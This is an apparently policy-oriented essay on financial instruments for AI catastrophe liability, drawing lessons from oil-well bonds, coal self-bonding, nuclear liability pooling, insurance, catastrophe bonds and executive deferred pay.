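The most detailed evidence on whether bonds change behaviour comes from oil and gas. An operator that has finished with a well must plug it to stop it leaking. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the state is left with an "orphan well". Small operators therefore have the same judgment-proof problem as an AI developer facing liability for a catastrophe.

In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all operators to post bonds. The requirement took effect in March 2002, but firms did not have to comply until they next renewed their annual licences. The state sets the renewal months, so firms could not choose a later deadline. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used these staggered deadlines to compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them. The table gives the main results from the paper's online appendix.

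| Outcome | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms leaving the industry | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% | Before and after the requirement |
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down about 5% | Firms with and without bonds in the same month |
| Orphan wells per lease, among departing firms | Down 65% | Three years either side of March 2003 |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | Down 25% | Three years either side of June 2001 |
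| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per drilling rig | Down 69% | Five years either side of June 2001 |

Almost all of the change came from small firms. The share leaving rose from 16.5% in 2001 to 28.3% in 2002 among the smallest fifth, but only from 7.0% to 7.1% among the largest fifth. Bond sellers based their prices on each driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), and many of the drillers with the worst records left the market.

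Most of their better wells stayed in use under new owners. The smallest three-fifths of firms gave up 12.8% of their most productive leases that year, compared with 3.9% in the years before and after. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and that some of the remaining lost production may have cost society more than it was worth.

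The figures for departures and output are more convincing than those for accidents, because violations and blowouts began to fall when the law passed, months before anyone had to post a bond under it. Something else that changed in the same years might explain the fall. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the fall in blowouts from 69% to 51%, which is still large.

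For ordinary harms, a trillion-dollar developer resembles the large drillers, which could already pay for the damage they did and hardly reacted to the law. A small company that deploys someone else's model is more like the drillers that improved or left. Bonds may therefore improve the behavior of small deployers more than that of large developers, except against catastrophes too large for any developer to pay for. Sureties would also find the risk of catastrophe harder to estimate than the risks in Texas, where they could consult years of records on thousands of drillers. There are only a few frontier developers, and none has a record of catastrophes.

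### How companies keep the bond and avoid the cleanup

Texas's problem with orphan wells continued after 2002. The state has a record backlog of more than 11,000, according to *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (Insurance Journal, 2026), and *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) puts the bill at $202 million. This doesn't contradict Boomhower, because the backlog might have been larger without bonds, but the bonds still left much of the cost with the public.

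The operator of an oil well has to plug it only after it stops producing, so the operator can put off the expense for years by pumping a trickle of oil. Similarly, if a developer's contract required a test for harm only when a model was retired, the developer could delay the test by keeping the model nominally in service. A fixed test date would prevent this.

A firm may also escape liability by selling a well to a buyer with less to lose, if responsibility for cleanup moves with the well. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found that American oil and gas wells change hands often, and that wells earning little are especially likely to go to firms with low revenue. After the transfer, they produce about as much as comparable wells but are less likely to be plugged. In Texas in 2002, however, most of the production that small firms gave up went to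 larger firms with better records.

A developer could likewise license a risky model to a thinly funded subsidiary or partner and let that company release it. The regulator would then have to keep the original deposit until the new owner had posted one of the same size. A harsher remedy comes from offshore drilling, where the government made earlier owners pay for decommissioning after the oil companies Fieldwood and Cox went bankrupt, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle*. A developer that knew it would remain responsible would be more careful about whom it sold to.

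### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

The law on coal mining allows three kinds of guarantee. GAO found that regulators held about $10.2 billion of them in 2017.

| Guarantee | What stands behind it | Amount held in 2017 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | Another company's promise to pay | $7.8 billion | The surety goes bankrupt |
| Collateral bond | Cash, securities, property or a bank's letter of credit | $1.2 billion | The assets lose value |
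| Self-bond | The coal company's own promise to pay | $1.2 billion | The coal company goes bankrupt |

A company could qualify for self-bonding if it had a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million in US fixed assets. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its US net worth. The regulators who wrote the rules in 1983 thought companies this sound were unlikely to fail.

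Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest American coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy. They had about $2 billion in self-bonds according to GAO, or $2.3 billion according to *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by the campaign group WORC. The head of the federal mining regulator said of self-bonds, "There is no money behind that promise" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program*, 2016).

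The regulators also found it hard to enforce their own rules. In 2015, Wyoming ordered one company to replace a $411 million self-bond with a better guarantee. The company went bankrupt before doing so. Wyoming let it keep mining without a valid guarantee, because closing the mine would have cut off the revenue that might pay for restoring it. In return, the state got a priority claim on $61 million if the company was liquidated. The company replaced the bond about 17 months after the order.

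The public seems to have avoided the loss. A government review in October 2017 reported that all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or expected to. They could do this because they reorganised and kept operating, but the guarantee was not supposed to depend on their survival. GAO asked Congress to abolish self-bonding for coal, but Congress had not done so by February 2026, according to GAO's page on the recommendation. The federal agency in charge of metal mining on public land had banned the practice in 2001.

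A deposit of a developer's own shares would in effect be a self-bond. Anthropic would pass any of the coal tests by a factor of thousands, but its shares would be worth least just after a disaster caused by its models. A regulator might also hesitate, as Wyoming did, to demand more money from a developer in trouble, especially if hospitals and government offices relied on its systems. Cash already held by a custodian avoids both problems.

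Even a surety bond may go unpaid if the surety fails. Alabama had collected only $127,000 of $760,000 in coal bonds after one surety failed, and Alaska had collected nothing from a $150,000 bond. These are small sums, and GAO rates the risk of surety bonds as low to moderate. The risk would be greater in AI if a few sureties guaranteed every frontier developer, because one accident could threaten all of those sureties at once.

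### Setting the sum

Coal companies' restoration guarantees have a mediocre record, even though the industry's costs are well understood. Companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the restoration in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, and regulators had not yet worked out the cost in the remaining 26%.

Some shortfalls came from a gap in the law that AI regulation could easily repeat. Regulators are not allowed to approve a coal mine that they expect to pollute water over the long term, so the original guarantee never includes the cost of treating the water. If pollution appears anyway, the regulator must ask for more money late in the mine's life, when the company may have little left. A regulator that licensed only AI models it considered safe would have the same reason to leave the cost of a catastrophe out of the deposit.

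Regularly reviewing the required sum helps only while the company can pay. Utah recalculated one mine's costs in 2014 and asked for $195,000 on top of the $445,000 it held, but the operator had filed for bankruptcy the year before and never paid. A review of a mine on Navajo land, whose operator was solvent, produced an extra $5.7 million. A regulator that is unsure about a new model should probably start with a large deposit and return some of it later, since collecting more may be impossible.

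Oil bonds on federal land were too small mainly because nobody updated the minimums. The minimum for a single lease stayed at $10,000 for more than 60 years. *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2021) puts the average bond at $2,122 per well, about 3% of a typical cleanup cost of $71,000. In 2024, the Biden administration raised the single-lease minimum to $150,000 and the statewide minimum, which covers all of a company's leases in one state, from $25,000 to $500,000. In June 2026, the Interior Department announced that it would cut the statewide minimum back to $25,000 to encourage exploration (Energy Connects, *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*). The law firm Bracewell (2026) describes a similar proposal to relax the stricter 2024 rules for offshore drilling.

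A 20-year AI deposit would have to last through five American presidential terms. If a regulation sets the amount, any administration during that time could reduce it and return the money. A contract with an independent custodian would be harder to undo, provided the government had no power to release the money early.

Utah recently moved away from flat rates and now requires larger bonds from operators with more wells at risk of abandonment, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). An AI regulator could similarly require larger bonds for systems that are more capable or less thoroughly tested, but it would still need a starting figure.

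The economist Charles Perrings considered how to set a bond for an activity that nobody has tried before. *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities* (1989) argues that companies have little reason to look for the future harms of such activities, and uses the drug thalidomide as the model of a disaster discovered too late. Because no past outcomes exist from which to calculate probabilities, research done in advance is the only source of information. In Perrings's scheme in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research in Activities*, the authority sets the bond in stages, which gives the company a reason to do that research.

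For a model, the first deposit might be based on the worst outcome that the regulator thinks plausible. If the developer then showed that the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, the custodian would return the part of the deposit that covered that risk. These refunds would give developers a financial incentive to do research that could rule out risks, but also to avoid looking too hard for evidence of danger, so somebody else would have to check the results.

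### Cash, courts and small companies

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) takes its objections from labour economics, where economists had long asked why employers do not make workers post a bond and forfeit it if they shirk. The paper applies three of the answers to pollution: moral hazard, a shortage of cash and legal restrictions.

An employer that holds a worker's bond can profit by falsely accusing the worker of shirking. A government that would keep a forfeited $10 billion has the same temptation, so it should not decide whether the trigger has occurred. Wyoming had the opposite temptation, to overlook a breach so that a company could survive. An independent panel would be less exposed to either temptation.

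Shogren and colleagues use farm pollution as their main example. Fertiliser from many farms runs into the same river, so a regulator that finds the river polluted may not know whose bond to take. The same problem could arise with AI accidents when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third connects it to the system that fails. If a bond is forfeited because a certificate is missing, the regulator doesn't have to establish who caused the harm.

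That trigger may face the legal objection, however. American courts generally treat a contract term that sets damages far above the likely loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. A private agreement that made a developer forfeit $10 billion for missing paperwork, when nobody had been hurt, would be clearly open to that challenge. A law that imposed the forfeit directly would be less vulnerable to it.

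The shortage of cash matters even to rich companies. With the returns assumed earlier, 4% in the account and 10% elsewhere, tying up $10 billion for ten years costs a developer about $4.3 billion in present value. Tan's model leaves out this cost. This cost would delay safe releases as well as dangerous ones, although Tan wants some delay. A surety that charged 2% a year would cost the developer about $1.2 billion over the same ten years, but the fee would reward safety only if the surety could tell careful developers from careless ones.

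Escrow and bonds would both be harder for small companies. A $10 billion deposit would exclude almost every company except the current leaders, which might welcome the protection from competitors. In Texas, the exit of some drillers made the industry safer, but a flat deposit would exclude careful newcomers as well as careless ones. A deposit that rises with the model's capability would have little effect on most small developers and deployers.

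Wyoming, where small firms make up about 80% of registered oil and gas operators, has chosen to help them pay for their bonds. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) describes a state-backed bonding pool with $45 million available to start it. The pool gives marginal operators credit based on their expected earnings, and they repay it through a levy over the life of the well. This keeps small firms in business, but if an operator fails early, the pool will bear the unpaid part of its bond.

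## Insurance, catastrophe bonds and liability shared among developers

Wyoming's pool takes on part of a driller's loss, and insurers do the same for most of the economy. Insurance can undermine efforts to give developers a stake in safety, because it passes that stake to the insurer. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company stays careful only if its premium depends on how much care it takes.

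Alternatively, the law can keep the loss inside the industry by making other developers pay what the responsible one cannot. Friedman's shared liability does this in the hope that developers will monitor each other, whereas catastrophe bonds and ordinary insurance rely on the price of coverage to discourage risk.

### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass on risks such as a Florida hurricane. Investors lend money at a high rate of interest and lose some or all of it if the hurricane strikes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), published in January, proposes the same arrangement for frontier developers:

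1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that issues the bond and holds the money.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the entity keeps their money as collateral in safe assets that it can sell quickly.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If the trigger occurs, the entity releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. The trigger might be a court award or a measurable event. If it never occurs, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

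The collateral is available to compensate victims even if the developer goes bankrupt. But unlike a surety, these investors cannot demand their money back from the developer, so the developer loses nothing when the collateral is paid out. Any incentive has to come from the coupon.

An AI Frontiers proposal would make part of the coupon vary with a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Developers would have to publish risk data and let outsiders audit them, and a better score would mean a lower coupon. The variable part matters because, with a fixed coupon, a developer could impress investors before the sale and cut its safety budget afterward.

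### What the coupon would buy

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price, so AI Frontiers starts with an estimate that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Investors in catastrophe bonds also want a reward for bearing the risk, historically about two to five times the expected loss. AI Frontiers assumes four to six times for something as unfamiliar as AI, so the coupon is

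2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support $357 million of collateral at a 14% coupon or $500 million at 10%, a range AI Frontiers gives as $350–500 million. It estimates that the market could reach $3–5 billion within years. The amount of collateral depends heavily on the initial guess about expected loss. If the expected loss were 5%, the coupon would be 25% to 35%, and the same $50 million would support only $143–200 million.

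The table compares the top figure, $500 million, with some past losses and forecasts. Trout collected the cyber figures and Friedman the other two.

| Loss | Size | Share that $500 million would cover |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike software failure, 2024 (insured losses) | $0.4–1.5 billion | A third or more |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 (insured losses) | $3 billion | 17% |
| US cyber catastrophe expected once in 250 years (insured losses) | $30 billion | 1.7% |
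| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 0.4% |
| Cyberattack on the US power grid (total cost over five years) | $1.02 trillion | 0.05% |
| Coronavirus pandemic, United States | $16 trillion | 0.003% |

A fund of $500 million would make little difference to victims of the larger disasters. It would also pay for damage that the developer could have paid for with its own money. Anthropic alone raised more than 200 times as much from its share offering and private sale. To reduce the judgment-proof problem, a bond would have to start paying where the developer's money ran out. A developer has no selfish reason to buy that kind of cover, but AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount as a condition of a licence.

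The incentive is also small. A developer that halved its expected loss would save about $5 million a year, whereas AI Frontiers puts the leading developers' spending on safety research and compliance at hundreds of millions. Each developer would pay $10 million a year for cover that pays out an average of $1.4–2 million a year. A company worth over $1 trillion would normally bear a risk of this size itself rather than insure it.

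An AI disaster would probably reduce the value of AI shares and the bond at the same time, which is a problem for investors who own both. AI Frontiers suggests that they could buy the bond and bet against technology stocks. This hedge might make the bonds easier to sell, but it would leave investors little reason to watch what the developer does afterwards. AI Frontiers adds that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, regulators would learn that the risk was higher than they had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they could not estimate the risk or already owned too many AI shares.

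### Bonds whose issuers choose the disaster

A related design, the AI risk bond, covers failures of today's systems, such as persistent false statements where accuracy matters. The developer itself would define the event that causes investors to lose their money. The rationale is that AI systems fail in ways even their makers don't foresee, so any official list of triggers would soon be out of date. Independent auditors would rate the developer's safety practices and its chosen trigger, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

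A formal model supports the design. It represents a system's impact as a random number, Z, which is negative if the system does harm. The number follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution with average μ and spread s. Investors lose everything if Z falls to the trigger, τ, or below, and the chance of that is

q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

An investor with one unit of money can put it in a safe asset that returns r, or in the bond, which returns R if the trigger does not occur. The investor's dislike of risk is a. Competition among investors pushes R to the point where the two choices are equally attractive:

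(1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

If a is 1 and the safe asset returns 4%, a bond with a 1% chance of paying out has to offer 5.9%, a bond with a 2% chance 7.8%, and a bond with a 5% chance 14.1%. Above a 35% chance, no return would attract this investor. A developer that halved the chance from 2% to 1% by making its system safer would save $1.9 million a year on a $100 million bond. Explaining the system better would also save money if the trigger is worse than the average outcome, because a smaller spread of possible outcomes makes very bad ones seem less likely.

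However, lowering τ has the same effect as raising μ. The developer can get the same $1.9 million without changing its system, by rewriting the trigger so that it is half as likely to occur. According to the proposal, investors will demand a higher return if the trigger is too narrow. In the model they accept a lower one, because they lose money only when the trigger occurs. Victims want a broad trigger, but they are not party to the sale. An auditor could give a narrow trigger a lower rating, but investors would have no financial reason to care about it. A regulator would probably have to set at least a minimum trigger.

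### Making rivals pay

Suppose the company worth 100, which has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000, has three rivals that can each afford to pay 300. Under Friedman's proposal, if the disaster happens, the company pays 100 and the rivals pay the remaining 900. This raises the industry's expected loss from 1 to 10, which is the full expected harm.

The company still expects to lose only 1, so it still won't buy the safeguard that costs 5. Each rival expects to lose 3, so none of them will buy it alone, and they would have to share the cost. Friedman expects them to do so through agreements on safety practices, outside audits and shared alignment tools, which are software that detects and restrains dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Such agreements among competitors may need an antitrust exemption. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* also describes another possibility, modelled on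 the group of large American law firms that compete for clients but jointly own an insurer.

Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each developer is, as the US agency that insures bank deposits charges riskier banks more. If the three rivals had risk scores of 3, 2 and 1, they would owe 450, 300 and 150. The suggested inputs to the score are computing power, the number of parameters in a developer's models and its revenue from AI, which mostly measure size. A developer could therefore halve its chance of causing a disaster without reducing its share, or reduce its share by selling less. To reward care, the formula would need to include audit results or something similar.

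Sharing liability could create moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has spent everything it has. This seems right, because in the example the company loses all 100 with or without the scheme, and the scheme only moves the 900 from victims to rivals. Friedman adds that the rivals have more reason to restrain a developer they think has become reckless. But they would also need a means of doing so, such as a right to inspect its work, which companies in a race will not readily grant one another.

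Friedman is less sure that bankruptcy should always come first. A failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might end up with somebody less scrupulous. Rivals could instead start paying once the liability passed a fixed sum or a set percentage of the developer's capacity, or when a public authority told them to. The developer might then have to repay them over time. But any developer in trouble could claim to be too important to fail, and Wyoming's treatment of its bankrupt coal company suggests that regulators would listen.

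Friedman also hopes that shared liability would slow the race between developers, but in Tan's model it could speed the race up. In the example where developers release once the prize reaches 12.5, suppose that a developer must also pay 20 towards the victims' damages if its rival causes a catastrophe. Letting the rival release first then costs more, so developers release once the prize reaches 7.5. Shared liability helps only if developers can use it to agree to slow down; otherwise it gives them another reason to hurry.

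The industry's ability to pay is also limited. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are together worth about $4.6 trillion, less than a third of the pandemic's cost to the United States. Other developers, such as Google, would add trillions more, but an AI catastrophe would cut all these values at once.

### What nuclear operators owe one another

American nuclear operators have lived with a version of this arrangement for decades. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability to the public so that companies would be willing to build reactors, and its present form has two layers of money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a report by the research arm of Congress, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor, plus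 a possible surcharge of 5%. The total available is

$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion

Above that, the operators owe nothing and Congress decides whether to provide more. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so if an accident used up the whole second layer, the owners would take nearly seven years to pay.

This is a weaker incentive than Friedman's, because the operator that causes an accident pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else, although it presumably also loses the use of its plant. A careful operator gets no discount on the second layer. Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, and the Fukushima disaster in Japan shows how large it could be. Damages to the public there have exceeded $90 billion, while the limit would be $47.8 billion if three reactors at one American site failed in the same way.

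No American nuclear accident has ever reached the second layer of coverage. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which produced the most claims, cost the insurers about $71 million. The operators' shared exposure may have contributed to this record, but so may federal licensing, which every reactor requires, and the effects of the two cannot be separated using the accident record alone.

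AI developers could easily afford a pool of this size. Five of them could raise $15 billion by paying $3 billion each, which is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's market value. But each of the five would bear a much larger share of any loss than each of the 95 reactors does, and one defect in a technique that all five used could leave none of them able to help the others.

Cover can become cheap when insurers know a risk well, as the first layer shows. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million in 2025 for its $500 million of cover, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.22% of the sum insured, compared with the 10% to 14% that AI Frontiers expects developers to pay.

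### When insurers make their customers safer

The insurer behind that first layer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts its premiums based on what they find. Trout cites it as a leading example of an insurer that works like a regulator. Trout claims more generally that insurance reduces harm if the insured company would otherwise take too little care, and if the insurer does enough to correct this to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

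Evidence on whether insurance improves safety is mixed. Studies that Trout cites found that insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increased small, frequent pollution. American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, and they were already safer than average. In the nineteenth century, fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. American workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout and colleagues, who credit better technology as well as the insurers' safety engineers.

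One study found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful. Insurers that cover company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly taught them how to avoid lawsuits. The most worrying case for AI is cyber insurance, where insurers have hired lawyers who help companies hide damaging information after a breach. This reduces what the insurer pays and makes the next breach more likely.

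Trout argues that several conditions separate the successes from the failures:

- The policy is large. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.
- The insurer specialises in one industry, or its customers own it. A customer-owned insurer, or mutual, gains directly when its members have fewer accidents.
- The insurer has few competitors. Otherwise, it may pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a cheaper rival.
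- The law holds the company responsible for harm whether or not it was careless. The insurer then has less to gain from clever lawyers and more from preventing accidents.
- The harm appears soon and has a clear cause.

The last condition is a serious problem for a long-run stake. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change anyone's behaviour. Some insurance policies cover events during the year, however late the claim comes, so the insurer keeps a stake in the harm for decades. Others cover only claims made during the year, so the stake ends with the policy. Even with the first kind, Trout notes, the person who sets the premium may charge too little and leave the losses to a successor.

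Trout proposes requiring a few frontier developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. A "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, would not satisfy the rule because the money would never leave the group. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars at annual premiums of 6% to 10%. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers did not.

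This insurance is unlikely to cover the worst cases, since Trout puts the commercial limit for one company at about $20 billion. The largest developers could pay that themselves, and Trout accepts that insurance would do little about damages too large for them to pay. The hope is that an insurer would judge risk more soberly than founders who are racing each other and tend to be optimists. I would be cautious about expecting this of a mutual, because those same optimists would own it. To address this, Trout would require a high financial-strength rating, which would make it harder for the owners to underprice the risk.

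Insurers also have to price a risk that changes every few months. They have managed this in cyber insurance, where American insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in the year of the NotPetya attack. But they kept losses down partly by excluding most catastrophes, and insurers missed the risk that a pandemic would close businesses for months. Trout argues that even a crude premium, based on how widely a developer deploys its models, would make the developer take into account some of the risk of growing so fast. Such a premium discourages deployment but does not reward a developer for making a given deployment safer.

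### Who pays when a deployed model fails

The company that deploys an AI model is often the first to pay for harm it causes, even if another company built it. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot invented. Deployers and developers can agree by contract in advance who will pay, commonly through an indemnity, which is a promise to repay another company for claims against it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the model. The institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, does not name any of these contracts.

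An indemnity protects a developer only up to the amount that the company giving it can pay. Suppose a deployer with $20 million builds a hospital service on a developer's model and promises to cover the developer's liability. If the model injures patients and they win $10 million from the developer, the deployer covers all of it. If they win $2 billion, the deployer pays $20 million and goes bankrupt, and the developer bears the other $1.98 billion. Indemnities from small deployers therefore weaken a developer's stake in preventing ordinary accidents much more than its stake in preventing catastrophes.

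The deployer's insurance may not help. Most existing business policies do not mention AI, and over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such "silent" cover in March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers are now adding explicit exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, produced forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and other insurers have filed exclusions too, and state regulators have approved over 80% of these forms. Policies almost certainly already excluded wars, nuclear accidents and failures of critical infrastructure.

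A few specialist insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million, that cover risks such as false statements, leaked data and copyright claims. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses that start with a fault in the underlying model, because one fault at a major developer could produce thousands of claims at once. This is sensible for the insurer, but it leaves the deployer without cover for the part of the system it cannot control. The insurer and deployer may also struggle to agree on what caused a loss, since without good technical logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a deployer's setup mistake.

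Several proposals address how the law should divide the loss. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on liability and insurance, favours letting developers, deployers and users divide it by contract, except when the victim is an outsider who had no chance to bargain. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they voluntarily obtained a certificate from a private body that the government oversees. Developers would then have a strong reason to meet the certificate's requirements, but much less reason to prevent misuse that those requirements didn't cover.

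### The liability law underneath

These instruments all have little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable. Liability insurers have little risk to price when their customers seldom lose in court, and Friedman concedes that rivals would have little to fear from sharing damages if courts didn't award them. American courts ordinarily apply a negligence rule and often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so developers and their insurers can limit what they pay by keeping the industry's standards low.

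The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill published in July for American states to adopt, would impose strict liability instead. A frontier developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had been careful or that the model had acted on its own. The bill counts any of the following as a catastrophe:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
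- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A developer with very many users could therefore reach 100 deaths through separate accidents rather than one disaster.

If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the whole sum from any one of them, which could then seek contributions from the others. This resembles Friedman's scheme but covers only developers that contributed to the model. Deployers would owe nothing under the bill, although other laws would still apply to them. The bill would also cancel any promise by a deployer to cover a developer's liability under it. For small deployers, this would mainly prevent bankruptcy, since they could never have paid for a catastrophe. It would matter more to developers whose customers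 include large banks.

A parent company that manages a developer's work would also be liable, so a developer could not avoid liability by releasing a risky model through a thinly funded subsidiary it manages. Passive investors would not be liable.

The bill's time limits suit slow harms fairly well. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. But if a developer has published a model's weights, liability covers only reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release. The developer cannot withdraw such a model, and a copy could still cause harm after that period.

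The bill does not require insurance or a deposit, so it leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved. It would work better alongside compulsory insurance or Friedman's scheme, and it would help either one by clarifying who owes what.

There are alternatives to strict liability. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would bring frontier models under product liability law, which normally requires proof of a defect, and treat their developers as manufacturers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence liability, but concludes that liability of any kind is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects makes matters worse. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce the risks before anyone is hurt.

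## Deferred pay and locked shares for people who run AI companies

Liability, bonds and insurance premiums all take money from a company, but a person decides whether to release a model, and that person may have sold their shares and left before a court awards any damages. Four kinds of pay arrangement can keep some of the person's own money at risk for longer:

- Vesting, as in the four-year share grants discussed earlier, makes people earn their shares by staying.
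- A holding period stops people selling shares they already own. It can continue for years after they leave the company.
- A clawback lets the company take back pay that someone has already received, if a stated event comes to light. Cancelling pay that the company still owes is easier, because nobody has to recover money that the person may have spent.
- Inside debt is money that the company owes to its own executive, such as a pension or a deferred bonus. If the company goes bankrupt, the executive has to queue with the other unsecured creditors and may get back only part of it.

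### How the form of pay changes the decision

Suppose a chief executive must decide whether to release a model. There is an 85% chance that it works and the company's shares rise by 40%. There is a 10% chance of a serious accident that hurts outsiders but leaves the company solvent, and the shares fall by 20%. There is a 5% chance of a disaster that bankrupts the company, makes the shares worthless and leaves creditors with a fifth of what they are owed. The table shows what $10 million of pay, due in ten years, would be worth in each case, ignoring interest.

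| Form of pay | Model works | Serious accident | Disaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares locked for ten years | $14m | $8m | $0 | $12.7m |
| Cash in a trust, with no conditions | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Cash in a trust, forfeited after a serious accident or disaster | $10m | $0 | $0 | $8.5m |
| Inside debt | $10m | $10m | $2m | $9.6m |

The executive with locked shares expects to gain $2.7 million from the release. The lock stops them from selling before the harm appears, but the shares' value still depends only on profit. Unconditional cash gives an executive no reason to prefer either choice, however long it is deferred. The other two executives would decide against the release, although the one with inside debt loses nothing in an accident that the company survives.

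Neither forfeitable cash nor inside debt would work well alone, because an executive who gains nothing from success would refuse any release with the slightest risk, including many that the public should want. Adding shares would reward success, but shares can outweigh the rest of the pay even when they are a minority of it. In this example, an executive with more than 13% of their pay in shares and the rest in inside debt would favour the release. With forfeitable cash instead of inside debt, the threshold is 36%. A founder who already owned $1 billion of shares would need another $1.8 billion in forfeitable cash to offset their expected gain from this release, and no board is likely to offer that.

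### What bankers' pensions show

Most of the evidence on inside debt comes from pensions. *Pay Me Later* (Sundaram and Yermack, 2007) studied the chief executives of 237 large American companies. Growth in pension rights made up about 10% of their pay, rising to 13% for those aged 61 to 65. Executives with a lot of inside debt relative to their shares ran their companies more conservatively.

Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2010) used the 2008 financial crisis as a harder test in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, which covered 371 American banks and bank holding companies. For each company, they divided the pensions and deferred pay owed to the chief executive at the end of 2006 by the value of the executive's shares and options, then compared this ratio with how the company fared in the crisis.

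The average company's estimated chance of defaulting within a year rose from 0.13% at the end of 2006 to 3.21% two years later. That chance was 1.05 percentage points lower, or about a third of the average risk, where the executive's inside debt ratio was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) above average. A similar difference in the bad loans already on the company's books had a slightly smaller effect. The comparison adjusts for the company's borrowing and the executive's age, tenure and total pay. The lead banks of 36 companies in the sample failed between 2007 and 2011, and failure was also less likely where the executive had more inside debt.

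*Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (2010) found a similar pattern in share-price losses, volatility and the risk of financial distress, but it covers the same crisis, so it is hardly an independent test. Shares seem to have had the opposite effect, if any. Bennett and colleagues cite work by Fahlenbrach and Stulz in which banks whose chief executives owned more of the company did worse during the crisis.

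None of this proves that pensions made bankers careful. Cautious people may prefer jobs with good pensions, and a cautious board may hire such people and insist on safer lending. In 2006, government supervisors had already given the companies with more inside debt better ratings for capital and management, which fits all these explanations.

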